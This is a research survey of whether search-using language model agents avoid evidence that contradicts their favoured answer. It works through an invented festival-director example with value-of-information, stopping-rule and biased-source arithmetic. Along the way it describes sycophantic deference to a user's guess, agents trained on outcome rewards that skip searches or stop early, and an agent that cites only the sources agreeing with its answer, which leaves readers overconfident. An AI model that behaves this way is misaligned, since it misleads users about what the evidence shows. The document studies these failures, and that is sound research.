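# Selective Information Avoidance by Tool-Using Language Model Agents

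## How a search agent gathers evidence, and where contrary evidence can be lost

A search agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers. It writes queries, opens some of the results, and decides when it has read enough. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a commercial agent that searches, clicks, scrolls and reads files across the web, and changes course as new information comes in. Selective information avoidance in such a system would be a tendency to look less for evidence because it contradicts an answer the agent already favours. Whether search agents have this tendency is an open question. It is hard to test because an agent can also miss contrary evidence when a query is badly worded, the relevant page is far down the results, or the number of searches is capped.

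*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" to mean the probability a language model states when asked for one, without assuming anything about the model's inner workings. That definition is enough for search agents too. For example, an agent believes that a certain person directed a festival if it would name that person when someone stopped the run and asked who directed it.

### The loop

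*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the agent loop that later projects adopted. The model writes out its reasoning, and when it needs outside information, it writes a query between two markers. The surrounding program extracts the query, sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the model's context (the text the model works from). The model then reasons again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches its limit on actions.

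Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, write this as a sequence of decisions. After *t* steps the agent has a history

H_t = (q, a_0, d_0, a_1, d_1, …, a_{t−1}, d_{t−1}),

where *q* is the question, each *a* is an action and each *d* is the set of documents that came back. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this history. The action is either another search or an answer, and an answer ends the run. The full record of a run, including the reasoning at each turn, is its trajectory; *AgentIR* (2026) defines it as a series of turns, each with reasoning, an action and an observation.

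This scheme does not specify when the agent should stop. Jin and colleagues' prompt lets the model search any number of times and answer once it needs no more outside knowledge. *CORE* (2026) also gives the model general instructions and leaves it to choose between answering and continuing. When the agent stops therefore depends on what the model has learned to do and on the budget.

In some systems, a search returns passages of text directly. In others, it returns a list of results, and the agent must take another action to read any of them in full. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave the agent a list of five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview, and let it open any page on the list. A document counts as surfaced once it appears in such a list, and as opened only once the agent reads its full text.

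### One run, and four ways to lose a source

Suppose a user asks an agent to check who directed the Orrin Bay Music Festival in 2011, adding that it was probably Daniel Verrill. In this invented example, the agent can search a few dozen documents about the town. Two support Verrill: a newspaper preview from March 2011 and a travel page that copied it. Two support Ida Amsel, the correct answer: an April notice appointing her director for that summer and the June minutes of the town's arts committee. The agent has eight tool calls, and each search or document opened uses one.

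In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 1,000 small document collections that roughly follow this pattern. They used made-up names so that a model could not easily answer from memory. A program wrote the documents, so the experimenters knew in advance which candidate each document supported.

Suppose the agent leans towards the user's guess, Verrill, though it need not. That leaning is its prior, meaning what it believes before it gathers evidence. A candidate answer that experimenters place in the conversation before the search is called a seeded hypothesis. Counter-evidence is evidence for any answer other than the one the agent currently favours, so here it is the notice and the minutes. For an agent that favoured Amsel, the newspaper preview would be the counter-evidence, whichever answer was correct.

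In a good run, the agent searches for the festival's 2011 director and gets a list with documents for both names. It opens the preview and finds Verrill, then opens the minutes and finds Amsel listed as director. The preview was published three months before the festival, so the agent searches for a change of director, opens the April notice, revises its view and answers Amsel. This takes five of the eight calls.

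The agent can first lose contrary evidence when it writes the query. A keyword engine ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so a search for "Daniel Verrill Orrin Bay 2011" moves both Verrill pages up the list. The minutes and the notice name Amsel but not Verrill, so they may not appear in the results at all. The agent would then miss them without refusing to read anything, because its query was a poor match for them.

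Contrary evidence can also be lost after a neutral query returns it. The minutes might appear third in the results, under the title "Arts Committee, June 2011", below a preview article with a headline about the festival's director, and the agent might open only the article. Pagadala and colleagues isolated this step by placing a page with the correct answer at the top of the first results list, with its usual title and snippet, so that the agent no longer had to find the page but still had to choose to open it. Agents can also learn from documents they don't open. The snippets in Xiao and Yu's collections often revealed which name a document supported, so an agent could take account of that name, or dismiss it, without opening the document.

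Even after opening the minutes and reading that Amsel was director, the agent may still answer Verrill, reasoning that Amsel ran only the office. This is a fault because the April notice confirms the minutes and the agent did not look for confirmation. Discounting a source can be sound in other cases, since minutes contain errors and an agent that accepted every page would be useless.

An agent can also miss contrary evidence by stopping too soon. If it searches once, opens the preview and answers Verrill, it stops with six calls left, when one more would have opened a document supporting Amsel. *CAVEAT* (2026), which examines online shopping agents in settings designed to steer them, calls this "premature search closure". Stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable if the first results are an unbiased sample, but it is a weakness if somebody else controls which results come first.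 A budget can also cut a search short. In the runs by Pagadala and colleagues, an agent lost its tools after 20 rounds of tool calls and had to answer with the evidence it had.

A bad query and an early stop look alike in a simple count, since in both cases the Amsel documents never surfaced. Telling them apart means reading the queries and checking how much of the budget remained. The final answer is less informative still. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that adds one false but plausible document to a searchable collection, separates acquiring a refutation from using it. Let *r* be the probability that the agent obtains a refutation of the false answer before it stops. Let δ₀ be the probability that it gives the false answer without the refutation, and δ₁ the probability that it does so with the refutation in hand. The overall chance of the false answer is

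d = (1 − r)·δ₀ + r·δ₁.

Two hypothetical agents each answer Verrill 90 percent of the time when they have seen nothing against that name. The first finds the Amsel documents in half its runs and, when it does, answers Verrill only 10 percent of the time. The second finds them in 90 percent of its runs but still answers Verrill in about 46 percent of those. Both give the wrong name in about half their runs. Only the first could be avoiding the documents in its search, because the second usually finds them and makes most of its errors afterward.

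### Where the prior comes from

In the example the user supplied the prior, but an agent often starts with one of its own. A language model stores a great deal of information from training, and for a real festival it might produce a name without searching. An answer from memory, without tools, is called a closed-book answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) obtains such answers by disabling every search tool. A correct closed-book answer cannot have come from search, though the model may have inferred the fact rather than memorised it. Memory can also guide a search. In the same paper, for every model examined, the key information in more than half the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document.

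An agent's earlier answer can also become its prior, as when a user returns to a conversation in which the assistant has already named Verrill. Pagadala and colleagues recreated this by collecting a model's wrong closed-book answers and replaying them as earlier turns of the conversation, as either a hedged guess or a flat statement. In another version, the user claimed to be certain of the same wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. This version changed both the speaker and the wording, so a difference in behaviour could come from either.

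Xiao and Yu used a milder user, who stated a belief, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check it. They also ran a condition in which the model had to state its own hypothesis before searching. In both conditions the agent has a guess to defend, but only in the first does defending it also mean agreeing with the user.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy usually means a model's excessive agreement with its user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it more exactly as inappropriate agreement, where the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreeing with a true claim is not sycophancy. If Verrill had directed the festival, an agent would have been right to confirm it.

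The difficulty is that a user's opinion is also evidence. The user may have been at the festival. Suppose the agent starts with no view between the two names, 0.5 each, and suppose that users who offer this sort of guess are right 70 percent of the time, whichever name is the true one. By Bayes' rule the probability of Verrill after hearing the guess is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

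If the evidence justifies a probability of 0.7, an agent that moves to 0.95 has gone too far, but the cause may be credulity rather than sycophancy. To distinguish them, Atwell and colleagues ask the model for its probability with no outside opinion, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion in the user's own voice. They measure sycophancy as the extra movement that appears only when the user is the speaker. They recognise that this control is imperfect, because mentioning one outside opinion and no dissent may already hint at what the user thinks.

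Most work on sycophancy examines the answers models give. A search agent could defer to the user earlier, when it chooses a query or a page to open, and its trajectory would then look very much like that of an agent protecting its own belief.

### What training rewards

Developers train many search agents by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer. Jin and colleagues give 1 if that answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. OpenAI trained its deep research model by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, and a second model graded the responses against known answers or, for open-ended tasks, written criteria.

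In group relative policy optimization, a common training method, the model attempts the same question several times. Each run's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of five runs give the correct answer, Amsel. The average reward is 0.4, so the correct runs score about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8, and every word the model wrote in a run gets that run's score. A run that reached Amsel after opening both sides' documents therefore gets the same credit as one that guessed it without searching. Wang and colleagues found that small models trained this way sometimes skipped the search or repeated the same query. An outcome reward encourages the model to look at contrary evidence only to the extent that doing so improves its answer.

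### The question, and five rival explanations

Two documents may be equal in length, reliability, relevance and ease of finding, while one supports the agent's current answer and the other contradicts it. If the agent seeks out the contradicting document less often, and only the direction of the evidence explains the difference, then the agent is searching less for evidence because it is contrary. This behavior falls short of active information avoidance, in which the agent also knows that the information is available and declines it for reasons other than the resources needed to get it.

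Cost, confidence, habit, ranking and deference could each leave the Amsel documents unread without any such effect.

Searching uses time and budget, and some training deliberately penalizes it. *SAAS* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty for each search action that its method classifies as unnecessary, but only in runs that end with a fully correct answer. An agent trained to limit its searches might stop after the preview no matter which name the preview contained.

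A confident agent might stop at the same point because it expects another page to change nothing. If it assigns Verrill a probability of 0.97, the value of information (the expected gain in decision quality from seeing more before deciding) may well be small. Even if that confidence is badly misplaced, the agent would be stopping because of it, not to avoid a page that might prove it wrong.

Habit is behaviour that does not respond to the evidence at all. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely decide to stop on the basis of their own judgments of the evidence, and that several small models, when told their budget, simply answer at the deadline. Such an agent would miss the minutes if they lay beyond the point where it usually stops.

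The search engine can also select which evidence the agent sees. A dense retriever uses a language model, which has knowledge of its own, to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks passages by how closely the lists match. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared passages that differed only in the answer they contained, and found that retrievers tended to score a passage higher when their underlying model rated its answer as more likely. If Verrill were a famous conductor and Amsel unknown, the Amsel documents could rank lower even after a neutral query. Keyword search produces a cruder version of this bias whenever the query repeats the user's guess, and Xiao and Yu acknowledge that their experiment does not separate the effect of such repetition from any preference for the guess.

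Deference to the user remains a possible explanation, since the agent may hold no view about the festival and search for Verrill because the user mentioned Verrill. Xiao and Yu regard the effects of a user's guess in their experiment as compatible with sycophancy, trust in the user, or confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If a prior belief comes from the agent's own memory and no user has voiced it, the agent may still favour evidence for that belief, but not out of deference to the user.

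## When stopping the search is rational

An agent that answers with tool calls left may have stopped because nothing it could still read would improve its answer. Whether that is true depends on the value of information, which is the expected payoff of deciding with the evidence minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. The agent calculates both from its own probabilities before it sees the evidence, so the value of a check does not depend on the result it turns out to give.

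Write H_i for the possible truths, e_k for the possible results of a check, and u(a, H_i) for the payoff of giving answer *a* when H_i is true. Then

VOI = Σ_k P(e_k) · max_a Σ_i P(H_i | e_k) u(a, H_i) − max_a Σ_i P(H_i) u(a, H_i).

In the first term, the agent picks its best answer separately for each result, while in the second it picks one answer for all results. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each term is the probability that the agent answers correctly.

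### What one check is worth

If the agent in the invented Orrin Bay festival example gives Daniel Verrill a probability of 0.8 and Ida Amsel 0.2, then with no further evidence it should answer Verrill and expect to be right with probability 0.8. Before answering, it could run a check that yields the right name 70 percent of the time, whichever name is right, or a better one that does so 90 percent of the time. The table gives the probability of each combination of correct name and check result.

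| Check | Result | Verrill is right | Amsel is right | Best answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% accurate | Verrill | 0.56 | 0.06 | Verrill |
| 70% accurate | Amsel | 0.24 | 0.14 | Verrill |
| 90% accurate | Verrill | 0.72 | 0.02 | Verrill |
| 90% accurate | Amsel | 0.08 | 0.18 | Amsel |

If the 70 percent check favours Amsel, Verrill's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. That is a large change in belief, but the agent answers Verrill after either result, so the check is worth 0.

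The 90 percent check can change the answer. An agent that follows it is right with probability 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90, up from 0.80 without it, so the check is worth 0.10. This value is the difference between the 18 percent of cases in which the check turns a wrong answer into a right one and the 8 percent in which it does the reverse. For any check that is equally accurate whichever answer is right, the value is the accuracy minus the prior probability of the favoured answer, or zero if that is negative. Any charge for the check is subtracted from its value, so the 90 percent check is still worth making at a charge of 0.05 but not at 0.15.

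Suppose next that the evidence warrants a probability of 0.8 for Verrill, but the agent wrongly puts it at 0.95. If the 90 percent check then favoured Amsel, the agent would weigh 0.095 for Verrill against 0.045 for Amsel and still answer Verrill. It therefore turns down the check as worthless, although the check would raise its chance of answering correctly from 0.8 to 0.9. Overconfidence alone causes this decision, but it looks like avoidance to an onlooker because the check was good and might have proved the agent wrong. The agent would also have turned down the check if the result was going to favour Verrill, because it did not know the result when it decided.

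Language models are likely to make such mistakes. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training models to stop at the right point. The paper notes that stopping well requires predicting what continuing would bring, and that models without such training struggle to predict even their own chance of success.

### Free evidence and the conditions on it

None of the checks above had a negative value before costs. I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, showing that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds forerunners in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer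 a probability based on more evidence if every probability is relative to some body of evidence.

The proof takes only a few lines. By Bayes' theorem, P(e_k)·P(H_i | e_k) equals P(H_i)·P(e_k | H_i). Define

g(k, a) = Σ_i P(H_i) P(e_k | H_i) u(a, H_i),

which is the contribution that result *k* makes to the expected payoff of answer *a*. Deciding with the evidence is worth Σ_k max_a g(k, a), and deciding without it is worth max_a Σ_k g(k, a). The first can't be smaller, since an agent free to choose a new answer for each result is also free to choose the same one every time. In the table, an informed agent takes the larger number in each row, while an uninformed agent has to take a whole column. For the 90 percent check that is 0.72 + 0.18 against 0.72 + 0.08. The two sides are equal only when a single answer is best after every result, as with the 70 percent check.

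Good also applied the theorem to evidence the agent already holds. Consulting one's own records is an observation, and the agent should make it if it takes almost no effort. The theorem gives a search agent no more justification for ignoring a page already in its context than for never opening the page.

The theorem is about expectations, so a particular document can still mislead an agent that did everything right. It also rests on several assumptions, which Skyrms makes explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that looking at something does not change it. Skyrms' counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Another is that the agent is certain it will update correctly on the result and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals has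 good reason to decline the experiment. The theorem also assumes that a belief matters only for the choices it leads to, so it leaves out any pleasure or distress in the belief itself.

Whether it is rational to refuse free information also depends on the agent's decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if the predictor expected the player to take it alone. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news is that one has performed it, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms supposes that the player may first look inside, and that the predictor is just as accurate about players who get this offer. A player who followed the theory and looked would take both boxes whatever she saw, and doing so would be a sign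 that the closed box was empty, so she refuses to look even though looking is free. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that, under plausible decision theories, Good's result also does not extend to agents whose probabilities are imprecise.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false, while Wheeler maintains that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. On either view, someone who defends refusing free evidence as rational has to identify the hidden cost or the assumption that fails.

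For language models, the doubtful assumption is that the agent updates correctly. Liu and colleagues point out that additional text in the context can lead a model to rely on something spurious. An agent that took this risk into account might reasonably leave a free page unopened. But the risk applies to pages that support the agent's view as well as those that contradict it, so it can't by itself explain why an agent would skip mainly the contradicting ones.

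### Looking more than one step ahead

One 70 percent check was worth nothing to the agent when it was 0.8 confident in Verrill, but two such checks are worth something if their errors are independent. If both favour Amsel, the agent compares 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072 for Verrill with 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098 for Amsel and changes its answer. Every other pair of results leaves Verrill ahead, so the two checks together are worth 0.098 − 0.072 = 0.026.

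A one-step rule continues only if the next check alone is worth its price. Here the first check is worth nothing alone, so the rule stops immediately at any price above zero and never reaches the second. A multi-step rule also counts the value of the later decisions that the first check makes possible. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* likewise argues that expecting further free information can make it worthwhile for people to acquire a small amount that would have been useless alone.

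The best plan runs the second check only if the first favours Amsel. If the first favours Verrill, a contrary second result would only return the probability of Verrill to 0.8, which would not change the agent's choice. If the first favours Amsel, which happens with probability 0.38, the probability of Verrill falls to about 0.63 and a second check is worth about 0.068. This plan runs 1.38 checks on average and is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than about 0.019.

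This agent stops as soon as a result agrees with its view and seeks a second opinion when one does not. This unequal treatment follows from the arithmetic, because only a contrary result leaves the question open enough for another check to matter. After a second contrary result, the agent should favour Amsel and check further only if doing so is worth the resources it uses, not merely because the result was contrary.

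The value of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. In the festival example, a travel page copied the newspaper's preview, so reading both amounts to one check. If the second 70 percent check only repeated the first, the pair would again be worth 0.

### Sources that lean towards the favoured answer

So far, each check has been equally accurate whichever name was right. Many real sources are more accurate when one answer is right than when another is, and a source biased towards what the agent already believes can be the best one to consult.

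Suppose a fan page for Verrill lists every festival he directed and some that he did not. If he did not direct Orrin Bay, the page leaves it out 60 percent of the time. An omission therefore proves that the answer is Amsel. At a prior of 0.8 that Verrill directed it, the agent finds an omission with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and each time it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The page is worth 0.12, more than the check that was 90 percent accurate whichever answer was true.

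A fan page for Amsel with the same bias always lists the festival if she directed it, and wrongly lists it 40 percent of the time if Verrill did. If the page lists the festival, the weights are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for Verrill and 0.2 for Amsel, so the agent still answers Verrill. If the page omits the festival, Verrill must have directed it, and the agent's answer is again Verrill. The opposing page has no value to the agent because neither result would change its answer.

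Randall Calvert's 1985 model of political advice showed that rational decision makers should sometimes choose advisers who share their leanings, even if those advisers' advice is no easier to get and no more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998) applies this result to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. When an adviser known to favour a plan recommends against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. *The Politics of Attention* (2018) models voters for whom attention takes effort. In the model, a voter who leans towards one candidate watches only for signs that the other is much closer to the centre.

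In all these cases the friendly source is valuable because it might contradict the agent's current answer. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) describes choosing such a source as a search for contrary proof, and compares it to a mathematician who is convinced of a proof looking for errors in it. The result therefore doesn't justify choosing a friendly page when the agent already knows what it concludes. Once a snippet shows that the Verrill page lists the festival, the agent has little reason to open the page, because it is no longer likely to be surprised. A page whose snippet names Amsel might still contain evidence strong enough to change the answer. An agent that opens the Verrill page and skips the Amsel page needs some other justification, such as doubts about the Amsel page's reliability.

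The friendly source is not always the better one either. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, show that the choice depends on the kind of bias. The fan pages could contain false listings, which is bias by commission. A source with bias by omission never publishes a falsehood but may leave out the answer. Suppose an archive leans towards Amsel. If she was director, it names her 70 percent of the time, and if Verrill was, it names him only 30 percent of the time. Otherwise it names no one. An agent with a prior of 0.8 on Verrill would err with probability 0.2 without the archive. With it, the agent errs only when Amsel is right and the archive names no one, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the archive is worth 0.14. An archive with the opposite lean misses Amsel more often, leaving an error probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14,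 and is worth only 0.06. In this case the agent should consult the archive that leans against its belief.

The best source to consult first also depends on how many looks the agent can take. In an example from Che and Mierendorff, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and each look subtracts 0.125. A friendly source can prove only the unfavoured answer, and an opposing source only the favoured one. Each supplies its proof 85 percent of the time when the answer it can prove is true. Suppose the agent gives Verrill a 0.7 probability of being right. With a single look, the expected net score is 0.785 using the friendly source and 0.665 using the opposing source. With two looks available, the best plan starts with the opposing source. It proves Verrill right about 60 percent of the time, and then the agent can stop. If no proof appears, the agent looks again. This plan's expected net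 score is about 0.793, slightly higher than that of a single friendly look.

Their general result follows the same pattern. When information is easy to get, an agent should act at once if it is nearly certain, consult the friendly source if it is fairly confident, and start with the opposing source if it is quite unsure. When information is harder to get, it should never consult the opposing source, and when information is too hard to get, it should not search at all.

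Other models support both preferring congenial sources and avoiding them, so neither is a general rule for rational agents. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026), the source that minimises expected error is neutral at a prior of one half and leans steadily further towards the favoured hypothesis as confidence grows. The model uses the mathematics of quantum probability, for sets of observations that have no joint probability distribution. It is unclear why documents in a search engine would behave like that, though the fan pages yield a similar preference with ordinary probability. In *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information* (Kesavareddigari, 2020), by contrast, an agent that receives reports from several biased providers errs least when all of them lean fully against the more likely event.

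People seem to apply such a rule anyway. Charness and colleagues asked 344 people to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, after choosing to get a report from one of two computerised advisers with opposite and fully disclosed biases. Participants chose the better adviser 64 percent of the time when it was biased toward their prior belief and 52 percent when it was biased against it. In control questions where one adviser was plainly superior, they chose it 89 percent of the time. Participants who always chose the adviser biased toward their belief were as common as those who always chose correctly. People have little reason to be attached to a belief about the colour of a ball, so faulty reasoning about sources is enough to produce selective exposure. Such reasoning can also work against the favoured answer. Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found that participants tended to consult the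 more reliable of two sources even when a strong prior made it the less informative one.

### Two thresholds

A longer search needs a rule for when to stop. The classic one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as observations come in. After *n* observations the tester computes the likelihood ratio

Λ_n = [P(x_1 | H_1) · … · P(x_n | H_1)] / [P(x_1 | H_0) · … · P(x_n | H_0)],

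and continues as long as it stays between a lower threshold A and an upper threshold B. Crossing B means accepting H_1, and crossing A means accepting H_0. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

An agent with a prior can apply the test to its posterior odds, which are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose it starts with odds of 4 to 1 for Verrill over Amsel, can run unlimited independent checks that are each 70 percent accurate, and stops once either name reaches a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. Each result for Verrill multiplies the odds in his favor by 7/3, and each result for Amsel multiplies them by 3/7. The agent needs two more results for Verrill than for Amsel to stop at Verrill, and six more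 for Amsel than for Verrill to stop at Amsel.

An unbiased agent that applies the same standard to both names can stop after two results that favor Verrill, but needs at least six that favor Amsel to reach the opposite verdict. This difference comes entirely from the prior, which favors Verrill. On average, the agent runs about five checks if Verrill is the right answer and eleven if Amsel is, because overturning the prior takes more evidence than confirming it.

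The thresholds should depend on what is at stake. In Che and Mierendorff's model, the range of beliefs at which searching is worthwhile widens as information becomes easier to get or mistakes become more harmful. Stopping at 0.95 may be sensible for the festival but reckless for a drug dose. Real documents also repeat one another and differ in quality, so the optimality proof does not directly apply to web search. *DRNOISE* therefore models an agent's research as a search that stops at some point, without assuming that this point is optimal.

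### Stopping and confidence

It may seem that an agent could work its way to confidence in Verrill by searching until the evidence happened to look good and then stopping. If the agent updates correctly on everything it sees, it cannot expect to gain anything this way. Its probability before a check must equal the average of its possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each is:

P(H) = Σ_k P(e_k) · P(H | e_k).

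This is the conservation of expected evidence. Skyrms derives Good's theorem from it in a more general setting, where the agent assumes only that the coming change of belief will be a legitimate way of learning. With the 90 percent check, Verrill's probability rises to about 0.97 in 74 percent of cases and falls to about 0.31 in the other 26 percent, for an average of 0.8. The Verrill fan page lists the festival 88 percent of the time, which raises his probability to about 0.91, and omits it 12 percent of the time, which lowers it to zero, so the average is again 0.8.

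The lopsided form explains how friendly sources can entrench opinions without breaking the rule. Most readers of the fan page become a little more confident, while a few learn that they were wrong. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, argues that people who rationally prefer like-minded advisers will mostly hear their views reinforced, and that the resulting bias can become permanent if information takes money or effort to get.

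Since each step preserves the average, choosing when to stop does too, at least for any search that must end. In the two-threshold search, the agent finishes on Verrill's side about 83 percent of the time, with Verrill's probability at about 0.96, and on Amsel's side about 17 percent of the time, with Verrill's probability at about 0.02. The average is again 0.8. The search is worth doing because the agent can expect to end up more confident in whichever answer it gives, even though it can't expect its confidence in Verrill to rise.

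An agent that updates correctly also has a limited chance of becoming confident in a wrong answer. If Amsel is the right answer, the likelihood ratio in favour of Verrill averages 1 at every stage. The ratio has to reach 4.75 to move the odds from 4:1 to 19:1, and the chance that it ever does is at most 1/4.75, or about 21 percent. No stopping rule can raise the chance above this limit, provided the checks are as accurate as the agent thinks.

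A reader who sees only part of the evidence can still be misled. Suppose the agent runs six independent checks that are each 70 percent accurate, and three results favor each name. The results cancel out, so the agent's confidence in Verrill stays at 0.8, and it gives that answer in good faith. If it then cites only the three sources that agree with its answer, a reader who also started at 0.8 and takes those sources for the whole search will end up at about 0.98.

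Selection of this kind also removes the limit on false confidence. Suppose the agent always runs six checks and, whenever at least two favour Verrill, shows the reader two of those. If Amsel is right, the agent will still get at least two such results about 58 percent of the time. A reader who thinks the agent ran only two checks will then raise their confidence in Verrill from 0.8 to about 0.96. A reader who saw the same two results but knew the policy would raise it only to about 0.87, since two favourable results out of six are easy to get.

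People make this correction inconsistently. Charness and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which many participants neglected missing information. But in an experiment in *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2022), where the bias in the signals was transparent, 63 percent of participants made unbiased reports. A list of supporting links at the end of an agent's answer usually gives the reader much less information, because it does not show how many other pages the agent saw or which conclusions they supported. The agent faces the same problem with a search engine that favours pages about Verrill. If it treats the first results as a fair sample, it will become overconfident, however carefully it reads them.

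## Why people choose not to know

People sometimes refuse free evidence even though, by Good's theorem, it never lowers the expected quality of a decision. Someone who cares only about deciding well would have no reason to refuse it. Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants a test for the herpes simplex virus and found that 5 percent were willing to give up $10 to avoid the result for type 1, and 16 percent for type 2, which most participants thought was more serious. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) review this experiment and many others, and ask what people gain by not knowing.

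### When declining counts as avoidance

Golman and colleagues call avoidance active when the person knows that the information is available, and either has free access to it or would still avoid it if access were free. The person need not know the content. For example, a lecturer can know that students have rated a course without knowing the ratings. People also avoid information whose gist they already know, as when an author learns that a journal has rejected a paper and doesn't read the referees' comments.

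The definition is hard to apply because nearly all information takes at least some time to get, and some also costs money. A patient who skips an expensive test may want to save money, may not want the result, or both. Patients can also use the price as an excuse, even to themselves. The herpes experiment avoids this problem because people had to pay to stay ignorant. The definition also excludes rational inattention, in which people ignore information to save mental effort.

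In the Orrin Bay example, an agent whose search did not return the arts committee's minutes cannot have actively avoided them. An agent that saw the title in its results and moved on might have actively avoided them, if it realised that the minutes could bear on the question. But opening them would have used up a tool call, so this counts as active avoidance only if the agent would still have skipped them when opening them did not use up a call.

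Golman and colleagues also count it as "avoidance" when people read evidence and then explain it away or conveniently forget it. It is often hard to tell whether a person did this or never looked, but a search agent's trajectory shows which documents it opened.

### Beliefs with a payoff of their own

Many economic models explain avoidance by assuming that people value beliefs apart from the decisions they inform. In Caplin and Leahy's model, a person may decline a diagnosis to avoid the anxiety it would cause. Brunnermeier and Parker describe people who enjoy an optimistic belief now at the risk of disappointment later. People can also value favorable beliefs about themselves. Eil and Rao gave people hints about how they had scored on an IQ test or how others had rated their looks. Those with discouraging hints were less likely to want the full result, and some paid not to see it.

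Let *v(p)* be the payoff from holding probability *p* in a favoured answer, whatever decision follows. Let *p′* be the probability after seeing the evidence, and *c* the cost of looking. Adding this payoff to the value of information (VOI) gives a new condition. The person looks only if

VOI + E[v(p′)] − v(p) > c.

The effect of looking on expected belief utility depends on the shape of *v*. By the conservation of expected evidence, *p′* averages out to *p*, so if *v* is a straight line, the expected change in belief utility is zero. If *v* is concave, meaning that each further gain in confidence is worth less than the one before, the expected loss from bad news is larger than the expected gain from good news. E[v(p′)] is then below v(p), so looking reduces expected belief utility even when *c* is zero.

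Suppose Verrill's biographer has written that he directed the festival and would like this to be true. The biographer gives it a probability of 0.8 and can run the free check that is 90 percent accurate, which has a VOI of 0.10. Let v(p) = k√p, where *k* measures the strength of the attachment. Without the check, belief utility is k√0.8, or about 0.894k. With it, the probability rises to 0.973 in 74 percent of cases and falls to 0.308 in the other 26 percent, so expected belief utility is

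0.74 × 0.986k + 0.26 × 0.555k ≈ 0.874k.

Looking therefore lowers belief utility by about 0.020*k* and raises accuracy by 0.10, so the biographer refuses only if *k* is above about 4.9. Here *k* is the value of moving from certainty that Verrill did not direct the festival to certainty that he did, so the biographer would have to value that comfort almost five times as much as giving the right answer. The 70 percent check has no VOI at this prior, so any positive *k* is enough for the biographer to refuse it. This kind of attachment therefore mostly blocks evidence that would not have helped much.

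Attachment to a belief can block more checks when the payoff depends on a threshold. Kőszegi (2006) considers people who turn evidence into coarse judgments, such as "I was right". Suppose the biographer gets a payoff *b* only if Verrill's probability is at least 0.75. Not looking keeps *b* for certain, while the 90 percent check loses it 26 percent of the time, so the biographer refuses the check once *b* exceeds 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38. If the prior were 0.7, just below the threshold, the same payoff would be a reason to look.

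By contrast, people who want to be right in general can benefit from the 90 percent check. If their payoff is proportional to their confidence in whichever answer they give, it rises on average because the check raises their expected confidence from 0.80 to 0.90.

The condition implies that people will accept unpleasant information if it is useful enough, and there is good evidence for this. When Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people about tests for a genetic condition, 33 to 47 percent wanted the test if no treatment existed, and 80 to 93 percent wanted it if there was a treatment. But concavity alone predicts more avoidance than people show. Eliaz and Schotter found that people would pay for information that could not change their choice, which suggests that curiosity often outweighs any aversion to knowing.

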